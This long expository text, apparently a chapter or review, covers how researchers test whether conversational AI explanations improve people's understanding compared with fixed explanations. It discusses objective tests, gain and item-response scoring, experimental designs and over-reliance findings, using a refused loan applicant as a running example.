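People can have practical ability without much comprehension, or the reverse. Native English speakers choose correctly between "I eat" and "I am eating" but often can't say why. Someone who has read a lot about spinning wheels may be unable to spin yarn. Buschmeier and colleagues think extreme cases are rare, because practice tends to deepen comprehension and comprehension tends to improve practice. They also concede that no test can isolate comprehension completely, because it becomes visible only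 through something a person does, such as answering a question.

The distinction matters because the choice of test can determine which explanation scores higher. If the assistant had only told Dana to pay off half of each card and apply again, she could have acted on that without knowing the reason. That version might score higher than a fuller explanation if the test measures action, but lower if it measures understanding of the reasons. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* therefore describes separate questionnaires for comprehension and enabledness, which participants completed after chatting with a language model about a board game, black holes or the sleep cycle. Enabledness is easy to picture for the board game, where a player can choose a good move. It is less obvious what someone should be able to do once they understand how black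 holes form.

"How does this work?" can be a request for a mechanism or for instructions, and the wording of a rating can blur the two. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker, who wants to know what to press and has no interest in radio waves. The paper suggests that people may judge their grasp of a mechanism by whether they can operate the device. When Dana rates how well she understands "how the system works", she may therefore be rating whether she knows what to do next.

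### Five objective tests

In a simulation task, the researcher might show Dana another applicant, who uses 30% of his available credit but has missed two payments, and ask her to predict whether the model would approve him. The question has a clear right answer, and she can't answer it by repeating what the assistant said.

A listener might predict a model's output correctly by common sense alone. Mindlin and colleagues asked people to predict whether a model would put a person's income above or below $50,000, and most adults can make a fair guess from someone's occupation, so they tested people before the explanations as well as after. They also chose equal numbers of high and low earners, so that people couldn't score well by always giving the same answer. If a lender's model refused 80% of the applicants in a test, for example, someone who always answered "refuse" would score 80%.

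Test cases also need to be chosen carefully. In a trial run with 80 computer science students, Mindlin and colleagues followed each explained case with a randomly chosen one. The two were often so different that students couldn't apply what they had just learned. But if the cases are too similar, people can copy the earlier answer. The main study used cases that differed from the explained ones in a few attributes.

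A correct prediction may also rest on a wrong reason, so it helps to ask listeners for their reasons. Mindlin and colleagues gave each person in their data a random value for "work-life balance", which had no effect on the model's prediction. Participants who cited it as a reason for their own prediction had missed something the explanations made clear. Mindlin and colleagues used this to filter out inattentive participants, but it could also serve as a test question.

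Researchers can also ask the listener to use explanations of several models to choose the best one. For example, three models might all refuse Dana, one relying mainly on her card balances, another on her postcode and the third on the day of the week she applied. Dana then has to choose the one that would make the fewest mistakes with new applicants. A buyer or developer of such models might face a similar decision. But Dana could pick the first model because it sounds sensible, without understanding how any of them works. The first model may not be the most accurate either, since postcodes can predict missed payments quite well. Researchers have to measure each model's accuracy to know the right answer, and a listener who guesses at random will still be right about a third of the time.

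A harder task is to locate a model's errors. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, deliberately trained a model of hourly bicycle rentals on little data, so that it made odd mistakes such as predicting more rentals in strong winds. A typical question would be which of six ranges of wind speed contains a large error. The correct range is the one where the model's predictions differ most from those of a model trained on all the data. The test suits listeners who will have to decide when to overrule a model, and it is directly relevant to over-reliance, which means following incorrect advice from an AI system.

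The weakness of this method is that a researcher must know where the model's errors are, and outside an experiment there may be no better model to compare it with. Common sense helps listeners here too, because few people expect strong wind to increase cycling. With eight such questions, someone guessing at random would get three or more right about one time in seven. The average score was about a third, compared with a sixth for guessing, which is some evidence about the group's understanding but little about any one listener's.

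Recall questions are the easiest to write and mark. Dana could correctly answer "What share of your available credit were you using?" with 90% at turn 3, despite her misreading. Buschmeier and colleagues argue that recall questions cannot establish understanding, which people show by using what they know in an unfamiliar situation. In comparisons of conversations, recall questions also favour the one that merely repeats a term more often.

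The correct answer to the last type of question is "cannot tell from this explanation". Xuan and colleagues used such questions to test whether people recognize the limits of an explanation. For instance, participants saw a local feature importance chart for one applicant and had to say whether a given feature was the most important one for all applicants. Answering yes or no is a mistake that ordinary comprehension questions would not reveal, because they cover only what the chart shows.

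But a listener who is simply confused may also choose "cannot tell". That was the correct answer to six of the ten questions in the experiment, so someone who always chose it would have scored 60%, more than the averages of 49% and 40% among people who saw an explanation without a chatbot. Xuan and colleagues address this problem by also reporting separate scores for the questions that the explanation could answer, on which the same person would score 0%.

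### From answers to scores

A listener who starts with a high score has less room to improve than one who starts with a low score. Normalised gain allows for this by expressing the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

gain = (after − before) / (maximum − before)

A listener whose score rises from 40 to 70 out of 100 has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, a normalised gain of 0.5. A listener who goes from 80 to 90 has the same normalised gain, with 10 of a possible 20 points. The formula for normalised gain has the same form as kappa, with the earlier score in place of chance agreement.

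Normalized gain exaggerates small losses near the top of the scale. A drop from 95 to 90 gives a gain of −1, while a drop from 40 to 35 gives −0.08, and the formula divides by zero for anyone who starts with full marks. A study that reports only "the average gain" is also ambiguous, because the researcher could have averaged the listeners' individual gains or calculated one gain from their average scores. Suppose one listener goes from 40 to 70 and another from 90 to 85. Their individual gains are 0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero, but their average score rises from 65 to 77.5, which is a gain of 0.36.

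Normalised gain also treats every question as equally hard. The one-parameter item response model drops this assumption. It gives each listener an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale, and relates them as follows:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If a listener's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. A listener with an ability of 1 has a chance of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73 on a question of difficulty 0, and 1 / (1 + exp(1)) ≈ 0.27 on a question of difficulty 2. Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties together from everyone's answers, so a question most people get wrong receives a high difficulty.

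This listener would correctly answer about 73% of questions of difficulty 0 and about 27% of questions of difficulty 2. If she took the easy set before the conversation and the hard set after it, her score would fall even if her understanding had not changed. The model can correct for this if some questions or some listeners link the two sets. This problem is common with conversations, because listeners ask about different things and a researcher may want to test each of them on what they discussed.

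Mindlin and colleagues used the model because they could not tell beforehand how hard each prediction would be. But when everyone answers the same questions, the one-parameter model ranks people exactly as their raw totals do and changes only the distances between their scores. It is mainly useful when people answer different questions. Mindlin and colleagues also estimated the difficulties separately for the first and last tests. This is adequate for comparing two groups on the last test, but an improvement that everyone shares can be mistaken for easier questions.

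The model also predicts that a weak listener will almost always fail a hard question. It gives a listener with an ability of −3 about a 5% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0, but anyone can get a two-option question right half the time by guessing. More complex versions add a minimum chance of success for each question, but they need more data.

### When to test

A test before the conversation shows what each listener already understands. Without one, a researcher has to assume that random assignment made the groups roughly equal, which is less reliable when the groups are small. But the first test can teach the listener something or alert them to what matters. If a researcher had asked Dana beforehand whether the size of the loan or the balances on her cards would count for more, she would probably not have misread turn 2. To avoid such effects, the study of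 language models as explainers (board game, black holes, sleep) tested comprehension and enabledness only after the chat. It could therefore compare groups at the end but not measure how much each person's tested understanding had improved.

The Solomon four-group design measures the effect of the first test. Researchers assign people at random to four groups, and everyone takes the final test. With invented scores, the result might be:

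| Group | Test before | Conversation | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 78 |
| B | Yes | No | 50 |
| C | No | Yes | 65 |
| D | No | No | 45 |

The first test adds 5 points by itself (B minus D), so it taught people a little. The conversation adds 20 points among people who took no first test (C minus D) and 28 among those who did (A minus B). The extra 8 points suggest that the first test also made the conversation more useful, perhaps by showing people what to ask about. A study with only groups A and B would report an effect of 28 points, but the effect would be nearer 20 for people outside experiments, who don't usually take a test before asking for an explanation.

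With this design, researchers need about four times as many participants in total to estimate those extra 8 points as precisely as a two-group study estimates its single difference.

The same reasoning applies when groups B and D get a fixed explanation instead of nothing. In that case the first test may favour the conversation, because someone who has just struggled with a question can ask the chatbot about it, while a fixed report may not cover it. Mindlin and colleagues gave the first test to both their groups, so neither started with an advantage. Their conversation group did better at the end, but only groups without a first test could show whether it would have done equally well without the test to prompt its questions.

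Testing listeners during the conversation can show when they come to understand, but it also changes what happens next. If a researcher stopped Dana after turn 3 and asked her to predict the decision on a smaller loan, the question might make her doubt her reading of the answer. Any later improvement would then be partly due to the test. Mindlin and colleagues made tests part of the learning phase. After each explained case, participants predicted the result for a changed version of it, which was meant to make them reflect and to counter overconfidence. Their results therefore apply to explanations combined with regular practice. A researcher could instead end each listener's conversation at a randomly chosen point and test them once. The test then can't affect later turns, but the study needs many more people.

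A test straight after the conversation is the most convenient and loses the fewest participants, but it favours whatever the listener heard last. Kruschel and colleagues say that their final questions capture "actual retained learning", but participants had to retain it only until the end of an online session that took 74 minutes on average. Mindlin and colleagues say that their design did not aim at long-term retention. If Dana plans to apply again in six months, a test several weeks later would be more relevant. But by then she may have learned about credit elsewhere, and some participants will not return. If those who found the conversation confusing are the most likely to drop out, the delayed scores will be too high.

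### Taking the system away

The listener should not have access to the system during the final test. Otherwise the test measures how well she can get answers from the system, as it did when healthcare workers could copy TalkToModel's replies. Kruschel and colleagues removed their chatbot and written guidance for this reason, and Xuan and colleagues removed theirs. The listener herself may confuse knowing an answer with being able to get it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know something when they could easily get it from a search engine or an AI system.

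Dana will usually have the assistant available when she needs it, so a test with the assistant switched on is a reasonable measure of how useful it is. Researchers can run this test after the unaided one. But the aided test can't show whether she would notice a wrong answer from the assistant, or what she could explain to her sister without it.

Removing the system also means removing the record of the conversation, since a listener who can scroll back through it doesn't need to remember what was said. In a comparison with a fixed explanation, the group that read the fixed explanation has to give it up too, or only the other group will have to answer from memory. The exception is a test of how well people read an explanation, because they need one in front of them. Xuan and colleagues took away the chatbot but asked about explanation charts for two new applicants, because they wanted to know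 whether people could now judge for themselves what such a chart can and cannot show.

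## Experiments comparing conversations with fixed explanations

The lender could have sent Dana a letter explaining its decision instead of letting her question an assistant. To find out whether people learn more from a conversation or a fixed explanation, researchers have to give each to a different group and then test both groups. TalkToModel and InterroLang, a 2023 system that brought chat explanations to language models, made such comparisons practical. Most of the evidence comes from four experiments. The conversation group understood more in two of them, but not in the other two.

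### Where the conversation helped

Zhang, Yang and Li tested 120 university students and staff in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023; journal version 2025). For each of five photos, participants saw three image classifiers that had given the same label, along with pictures showing which parts of the photo had influenced each classifier's label. Some participants saw LIME pictures, which outline the important regions, and others saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, which colour them. Participants had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new photos. In one example, all three classifiers recognized a Siamese cat, but the best one relied on the cat's head and body and ignored the background.

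Half the participants then typed questions to what they believed was an AI system, but a machine-learning expert wrote the replies, a setup called a Wizard-of-Oz study. The other half studied the explanations alone for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation. Everyone then made the same five choices again.

With LIME, the share of correct choices rose from 0.38 to 0.53 after a conversation and from 0.37 to 0.40 after reading. With Grad-CAM, it rose from 0.82 to 0.92 after a conversation and fell from 0.81 to 0.79 after reading. For both methods, the conversation group gained 0.12 more than the readers, or about 0.6 of a question out of five. People who talked to the expert also raised their ratings of their own understanding by about 1.3 points on a 7-point scale, while the readers raised theirs by 0.3 or less. Their trust in the explanations increased too, but Zhang and colleagues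 did not test whether it was justified. They had chosen photos for which the better classifiers had the more sensible explanations.

The transcripts contain misreadings that the experts had not expected. Several people thought a heatmap showed the animal's temperature. One asked, "if these are pictures, how do they figure out the heat". Others mistook LIME for the classifier. Of the 397 questions, 186 were about explanation methods and 153 about machine learning in general, while only 16 were about how to read the diagrams.

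The experiment's main weakness is that it does not separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the extra information it supplied. Both groups had a page with a new example picture and written descriptions of the classifier and the explanation method, but only the expert could define further terms and correct mistakes. A fuller page that answered common questions and warned that a heatmap does not show temperature might have produced some of the gain without any conversation.

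Mindlin and colleagues came closer to giving both groups the same material. One group clicked on questions to see the answers, such as which attributes had the biggest impact on the income model's prediction, while the other saw all the answers at once in a report. Nobody could type a question, so the conversation consisted of choosing what to read and in what order.

The group that chose questions did better on the final prediction test (p = 0.004). Pairing each of the 53 people in that group with each of the 54 report readers gives 2,862 pairs. Based on the published test statistic, the report reader scored higher in about 1,003 of them, counting ties as half, so the person who chose questions scored higher about 65% of the time. On the test before the explanations, the figure was about 54%. The p-value seems to come from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected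 direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.008, which is still strong evidence.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the model or in how confident they were. Their predictions during the learning phase, made right after each explanation, also did not differ significantly. Choosing questions may therefore have helped people remember or combine what they had learned more than it helped them understand it initially, though the learning-phase test may have missed a difference.

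The analysis covers only 107 of the 200 participants. Some exclusions are routine, such as excluding people who failed attention checks. But Mindlin and colleagues also excluded anyone who gave the irrelevant "work-life balance" value as a reason for a final prediction, and that mistake can mean the explanation failed. If one format led more people to make this mistake, excluding them would make that format look better than it was.

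#### The order of the questions

Mindlin and colleagues also compared the questions chosen by the 15 people who improved most with those chosen by 15 who did not improve. The successful group asked more questions. They typically began with the most important attributes, then asked what would happen if a single attribute changed and the rest stayed the same. The other group more often started with single attributes or stopped early. Both groups rated the single-attribute answers least useful, although the successful group had used them far more.

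Nobody assigned the sequences, so people who followed different ones may also have differed in other ways, as in Fisher's study of questions and recall. Sorting people by improvement also favours those who began with low scores. An experiment that gave everyone the same questions in different orders could show whether a system should lead listeners from the overview to the details.

### Where it made no difference

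Kruschel and colleagues had 42 participants predict hourly bicycle rentals using the deliberately flawed model and charts of how each feature affected its predictions. One group could also question a chat assistant built on an OpenAI language model. The comparison group instead had a page of questions and answers, a kind of help that Zhang's readers lacked. The researchers wrote this page partly from common questions in a pretest. Everyone practised on 16 cases with feedback, then worked on new cases without feedback or assistance.

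| Measure | Chat assistant | Questions and answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.73 | 97.87 | Model alone: 120.56 |
| Correct answers on how the model behaves | 50% | 47% | Guessing: 20% |
| Correct answers on where the model errs | 34% | 31% | Guessing: 17% |

None of the differences between the groups was significant. Across all groups, participants had a lower average error than the model (99.31 against 120.56), but this doesn't show that either kind of help worked. The researchers had chosen half of the practice cases because the model did badly on them, so people could have learned to correct its predictions from the feedback alone.

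In the experiment by Kruschel and colleagues, the difference in understanding of the model was about 0.15 standard deviations. With roughly 21 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with either a considerable benefit from the chat assistant or moderate harm. Kruschel and colleagues write that the differences were so small that even a much larger sample would probably not change the result, which is too confident given this interval.

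Participants also used the help only modestly, and they may have got most of what they needed from the charts. The planned full study will vary the charts, the feedback and the type of assistance separately, and will include a group with no assistance. No results appear to be out yet.

The largest of the four experiments is by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*. They asked 306 people recruited online to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right about seven of them. There were five groups:

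- Advice only, with no explanation.
- A dashboard with tabs for five kinds of explanation, including feature importance, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the applicant's data.
- A conversation in which people chose questions with buttons and received the same kinds of explanation.
- A similar conversation with prompts that led people back to the three facts they had called most important.
- A conversation with GPT-4, which could run the same explanation methods and accepted typed questions.

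People using a dashboard can choose what to look at and try out changes, so it is not strictly a fixed explanation, but they can't tell it what puzzles them.

The results hardly support the claim in the paper's abstract that the conversational interface led to better understanding. Ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two button conversations. The only significant difference on an objective measure was that the GPT-4 conversation group scored lower than those three groups.

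That objective measure is questionable, however. Participants named the three facts that had most influenced their own decision, and He and colleagues scored how well these matched the facts that had mattered most to the model. Someone who understood the model perfectly but thought it was wrong could get a low score. A safer conclusion is that the GPT-4 group reasoned less like the model. Since they also agreed with its advice at least as often as any other group, they may have accepted its conclusions without adopting its reasons.

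The conversations also took longer. Participants spent an average of 34 minutes with the dashboard, 45 to 52 minutes with the button conversations and 62 minutes with GPT-4.

### Following advice that is wrong

A loan officer who uses an AI system should follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Because participants decided twice, He and colleagues could see what the advice and explanations had changed. They used four measures of reliance, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas:

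- Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the advice / all decisions
- Switch fraction = decisions switched to match the advice / decisions that at first differed from it
- Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice / all wrong first decisions followed by right advice
- Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) = right first decisions kept despite wrong advice / all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

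*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) shows case by case that RAIR and RSR exclude every decision on which the person and the system agreed from the start. Such agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the system.

Suppose a participant at first disagrees with the advice on six loans. On four of them the advice is right, and she switches on three, so her RAIR is 3/4. On the other two the advice is wrong, and she keeps her original decision on one, so her RSR is 1/2. Her switch fraction is 4/6. If she had followed the advice every time, her RAIR would have been 1 and her RSR 0.

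The last column of the next table follows from the paper's published averages but does not appear in the paper. If a group followed the advice on *r* of the seven loans where it was right and *w* of the three where it was wrong, its agreement fraction is (*r* + *w*)/10 and its accuracy is (*r* + 3 − *w*)/10. Subtracting the second from the first and solving for *w* gives *w* = (10 × agreement − 10 × accuracy + 3)/2.

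| Group | Agreement | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy | Wrong advice followed, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 2.1 |
| Dashboard | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 2.6 |
| Buttons | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 2.6 |
| Buttons with prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 2.8 |

Explanations of every kind made people follow the model more, whether or not it was right. The dashboard group, for example, followed about 0.8 more correct recommendations than the advice-only group, but also about 0.5 more incorrect ones. Overall accuracy therefore did not differ significantly between the groups. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 0.70, higher than any group's average.

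Over-reliance was worst with GPT-4, whose users had a significantly lower RSR than dashboard users (0.11 versus 0.29). The difference was small in absolute terms, since the GPT-4 group followed about one more piece of wrong advice for every four people. Each person received only three pieces of wrong advice, so an individual RSR depends on at most three decisions. The button conversations did not differ significantly from the dashboard, so the experiment does not show that conversation in general makes people less critical.

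The GPT-4 group was also a follow-up outside the preregistered plan, and He and colleagues recruited its participants separately. Differences between these participants and the original ones could explain part of the result.

He and colleagues suggest that fluent answers strengthened the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants who rated the explanations as more useful tended to have a lower RSR (a rank correlation of −0.30), as did those who felt the explanations had helped them understand the features (−0.29). But people who were generally inclined to trust automated systems also gave higher ratings and had a lower RSR, which could produce these correlations without any illusion. Another possibility is that participants used GPT-4 as a second adviser. Some asked for its opinion outright, for instance on whether an application was creditworthy.

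*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among 57 people who checked alerts about attacks on drones. This should not count as a replication, because the means, standard deviations and test statistics for all four measures of reliance are identical to those in He's paper for the advice-only, dashboard and GPT-4 groups. Independent data from two experiments with different numbers of people, tasks and groups would almost never match so exactly.

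#### Arguments from outside the model

A conversation can also make a bad decision more convincing by adding background knowledge. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding* (2025), Feustel, Schindler and colleagues had 80 people discuss a credit decision in one chat and a diabetes prediction in another. In one of the two chats, the system could offer arguments about the subject as well as explanations of the model, such as that lenders like to see income paid directly into a checking account. Half the participants unknowingly dealt with a model that systematically gave wrong answers because it was trained on reversed labels.

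In the credit chats, users who had asked for arguments rated their agreement with the reversed model's decisions at 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.30 in the other chats. The researchers had expected the arguments to help users notice that the model was reversed, but they seemed to have the opposite effect. For diabetes there was no such difference (3.12 and 3.13).

One plausible reason is that the arguments explained why a fact such as savings is relevant to a loan, and that explanation sounds just as sensible when the model refuses people *because* they have savings. Users also asked for counterfactuals in only 36% of the chats where arguments were available, compared with 71% of the other chats. Counterfactuals might have revealed the model's error, for example by showing that an applicant would have been approved with less money in the bank.

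The evidence for persuasion is weak, though. Users chose whether to ask for arguments, and those who did may already have been more receptive. Across both topics, the "other chats" with the reversed model include 10 in which arguments were available but the user never asked for any. Feustel and colleagues also corrected their significance tests for three comparisons at a time, although their results table contains twelve. The credit result would not be significant after a correction for all twelve. Users also only rated their agreement, so we don't know whether anyone would have acted on the reversed advice.

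### Smaller trials from 2026

In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) had health workers and students use both a dashboard and a chat assistant to study a model that predicts heart disease. Both interfaces used the same explanation methods. Ten people took part, but only five passed the quality checks.

When asked to name the feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five participants answered correctly with the chat assistant. With the dashboard, all five instead named the feature that mattered most across patients. The dashboard showed both rankings side by side, and two people wrote that they weren't sure which one to use. The chat assistant has the advantage of answering the specific question asked, but as with TalkToModel, people could copy the answer it displayed.

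The chat format also misled one participant who, when asked to describe the model that made the predictions, named Gemini, the language model that ran the conversation. Most participants found the assistant easier to use and clearer than the other interface, but median trust in the two was the same. All three participants who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined both interfaces.

*Explainability Assistant* (2026) describes a test of the same software with three energy experts. They answered 100% of questions correctly with the chat assistant and 93% with a dashboard, but with so few people, one or two answers could account for the difference. *SimXAI* (2026) compares two conversational agents with each other, which can help designers choose between them but does not show whether either is better than a fixed explanation.

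### Why the results disagree

| Study | Explainer and questions | Use of the conversation | Comparison | People | Tested understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Hidden human expert; typed | 27 turns on average | Same explanations, read alone | 120 | Better with conversation |
| Mindlin and colleagues | Program; preset | More questions among those who improved most | Report with all the answers | 107 | Better with conversation |
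| He and colleagues, buttons | Program; preset | At least two explanations per loan | Dashboard | 184 | No significant difference |
| He and colleagues, GPT-4 | Language model; typed or suggested | About 32 messages each | Dashboard | 122 | Worse, on a questionable measure |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Language model; typed | Modest | Written questions and answers | 42 | No significant difference |
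| Barbu and colleagues | Language model; typed | Six tasks | Dashboard | 5 | Mixed, with the system still available |

A human explainer may well be better than a program, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Mindlin's participants gained from a chat window that used neither a human nor a language model. None of these experiments compared a human expert with a language model on the same task. The study by He used GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Today's models are far more capable, so its results may understate both how well a current assistant could explain and how persuasive it could be.

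Being able to type questions does not explain the pattern either. Typed questions were associated with a gain in Zhang's experiment, no difference in Kruschel's and a lower score in He's. Preset questions were associated with a gain in Mindlin's experiment but not in He's.

Low use could reasonably explain Kruschel's result, since participants barely consulted the assistant. But the GPT-4 group sent about 32 messages each and spent longer than any other group, and did not do better. The content of people's questions may matter more than the number. Nearly half of the questions to Zhang's experts were about what the explanation methods were and how they worked, while GPT-4's users mostly requested another explanation, greeted it or asked for its opinion. Similarly, in interviews by Xuan and colleagues, giving people more explanations through either a dashboard or an ordinary chat assistant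 did not reliably correct the misreadings they had already formed. In the online experiment, a chatbot that also told people what an explanation could *not* show did improve their test scores.

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. Mindlin's result corresponds to a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations. An experiment as small as Kruschel's would miss a difference of that size about three times in five. The experiment by He and colleagues, with about 61 people per group, would have detected it about two times in three, even at their strict significance threshold. Their failure to find a difference is therefore stronger evidence than Kruschel's, but most of their measures of understanding were ratings. Mindlin's groups did not differ on ratings either, so these two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to.

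The quality of the fixed explanation fits the results better than any of these. The page that Zhang's readers studied had left people in the conversation group confused about basic points, such as what a heatmap shows, and Mindlin's readers had to find their way through a report that gave every answer at once. In both experiments, the conversation did better. It had no advantage over He's dashboard, which let people pick the explanation they wanted, or over Kruschel's written answers, which addressed questions that people had asked. This is only a hypothesis, because there are just four experiments and they differ in many other ways. Still, before building a chat assistant for people like Dana, a lender could collect the questions that applicants ask most often and answer them in the letter.

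## Telling the effect of the explanation from the effect of the talk around it

Suppose a lender runs a trial in which applicants who question the assistant average 74 out of 100 on a test about the decision, and applicants who get a letter average 55. The trial shows that people learned more with the assistant. It doesn't show that the assistant's explanation was better, because a conversation differs from a letter in at least six ways, and each of them could affect the score:

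- The listener gets different information. Dana learns what revolving credit is because she asks, while someone reading the letter may never find out.
- She usually spends more time on the subject.
- She chooses the topic, so she can ask about what puzzles her and skip what she already knows.
- She makes an effort. To ask a question, she has to work out what she doesn't understand, which may help her even before the assistant replies.
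- The assistant has a tone. It reassures her about her payments and says it is sorry about the rain.
- She may come to trust the assistant more than a letter, and so accept what it tells her more readily or check it less.

The 19-point difference alone can't show how much each of these contributed. They also affect one another. A friendly tone, for instance, may encourage people to ask more questions, which gives them more information and takes more time.

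Researchers deal with this by making the groups equal in some of these respects. Zhang's readers had as much time as an average conversation took, but less information. Mindlin's readers had the same answers but could not choose what to read.

### Equal time and equal information

Equal time is easy to arrange, but it doesn't ensure that people spend the same amount of time on the explanation. If Dana talks to the assistant for five minutes, the lender can give another applicant five minutes with the letter, but he may finish reading in one minute and wait for the other four. Dana spends part of her five minutes typing. Researchers can record how long people read, but they can't make them concentrate.

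To equalize information, researchers have to put everything the explainer covers into the text as well. VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007) did this for tutoring in *When are tutorial dialogues more effective than reading?* Earlier experiments had not always confirmed the common assumption that talking to a tutor works better than reading, and their tutors had sometimes covered different content from the text. VanLehn and colleagues therefore ran seven experiments in qualitative physics in which all students covered the same content.

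In some experiments, a computer tutor asked a "why" question, the student typed an answer, and the tutor started a dialogue about any step that was missing or wrong. Students in one comparison group answered the same questions and got help at the same points, but their help was a short text that the researchers had written by turning the tutor's dialogue into a monologue. The comparison therefore holds the content constant, and because both groups had to write their own answers, it also holds much of the students' effort constant.

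Students who had never taken college physics did reliably better with dialogue than with text, with large effects, when the material was written for students who had taken it. When the material suited the students' level, dialogue was not reliably better. This fits the pattern in the AI experiments, where conversation helped most when the fixed explanation left people confused. A letter that mentions "revolving credit" without defining it would put Dana in the same position as the students who had never taken college physics.

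Even this control is incomplete, because two explanations can cover the same content but help a particular reader to different degrees. If a tutor breaks a hard step into three easy ones, the student hears steps she would have to work out herself from a compressed text. Part of the novices' large gain may therefore still have come from extra information.

Researchers had an earlier reason to think that taking part matters, because in several studies of typed tutoring, students who wrote more words per turn learned more. But VanLehn and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, and a student who already understands the material has more to write.

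### Reading somebody else's conversation

A yoked control pairs each listener with someone who reads the transcript of her conversation. If Dana exchanges eight turns with the assistant, her partner Omar reads the same eight turns, one at a time and at the speed they appeared. Both see the same words for the same length of time, but Omar doesn't choose the questions or have to think of any.

People who overhear a conversation are in a similar position. Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by addressees and overhearers*, compared them with the people taking part. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) say the results confirmed a prediction of what they call the collaborative theory, that partners understand better than overhearers. In this theory, a listener helps the speaker get the meaning across, for example by suggesting another phrasing or asking for a repair, as in "you mean the small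 metal thing shaped like an L?"

In *Grounding in communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) give an example in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She doesn't quite catch the question and asks "have a car?", and she answers no only after he confirms. Clark and Brennan argue that people in conversation work towards both believing that the listener has understood. An overhearer who had missed "husband" instead would have got no help from this exchange.

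The same problem makes a yoked comparison hard to interpret. Omar may already know what revolving credit is, so he learns nothing from turns 5 and 6. He may be wondering whether his age counted against him, which Dana never asked. She could also end the conversation when she was satisfied, while he has to stop where she did. If Dana scores higher, taking an active part may have helped her, or the transcript may fit her better. Pairing people who start with similar knowledge would reduce the mismatch but not remove it. Omar has one possible advantage, because he sees the assistant correct Dana's misreading of the answer and can learn from her mistake without making it.

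None of the four main experiments that compared AI conversations with fixed explanations used a yoked control, in which each participant reads the transcript of another participant's conversation. With one, Zhang and colleagues could have tested whether their readers needed their own conversations or whether reading a good transcript of someone else's was enough.

### A design for the loan decision

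Two other controls change the conversation itself. One removes a component, such as the assistant's questions, and the other changes the tone while keeping the facts the same. Removing a component usually shortens the conversation too, so the researcher has to decide whether to put anything in its place. Changing the tone can alter the facts by accident.

The lender could combine these controls in one experiment. Every participant plays a refused applicant with Dana's finances, so an explanation given to one is true for all. The lender matches each person in group A with one person in each of groups B to E, who gets as much time as the group A person's conversation took. The scores are invented.

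| Group | What participants get | Average score | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A free conversation with the friendly assistant | 74 | |
| B | The partner's questions to type in, and the replies the partner got | 68 | A − B: choosing the questions, and getting replies that fit (6 points) |
| C | The partner's transcript to read | 64 | B − C: the effort of typing the questions (4 points) |
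| D | The explanations from that transcript, as continuous text | 63 | C − D: seeing the questions and the talk around the explanations (1 point) |
| E | The lender's standard letter | 55 | D − E: information that the letter lacks (8 points) |
| F | A free conversation with the same assistant in a plain tone | 71 | A − F: tone, and whatever the tone leads people to ask (3 points) |

The steps from A to E add up to the original 19 points. Given these results, the lender could get 8 of those points by rewriting the letter. But typing someone else's question takes less effort than thinking of one, so B − C probably understates the value of effort, and A − B includes the rest.

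Group F measures more than tone, because people may ask a plain assistant fewer questions and so hear less of the explanation. The lender could keep the content constant by giving some readers in group C a transcript with the friendly phrases rewritten. That would isolate the effect of tone on a reader, but not its effect on whether someone asks another question.

Researchers can't assign people to trust something, so trust has no group and can only be measured. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice, and adds that conversation records miss most of people's private beliefs and later decisions. The lender should therefore ask participants how much they trust the assistant and also record whether they follow it when it is wrong.

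Smaller differences also take larger groups to detect. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the lender would have an 80% chance of detecting the full 19-point difference with fewer than 20 people per group. For the same chance of detecting the 4-point step from B to C, it would need about 390 per group, or somewhat fewer if partners' scores tend to rise and fall together.

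### Telling the explainer to check and adapt

Most researchers vary only one or two things at a time. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) kept the explainer the same and changed its instructions. Participants chatted for up to 15 minutes with Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model, about the board game Quarto, black holes or the sleep cycle. For one group, the instructions only told the model to act as an explainer. For the other, they also told it to find out what the listener did and didn't know and adjust its help to match, without announcing this.

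The researchers analysed the results of 277 people:

| Measure | Default model | Model told to check and adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the conversation | 12 min 26 s | 13 min 25 s |
| Messages from the listener | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Rating of how well the model worked with the listener (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
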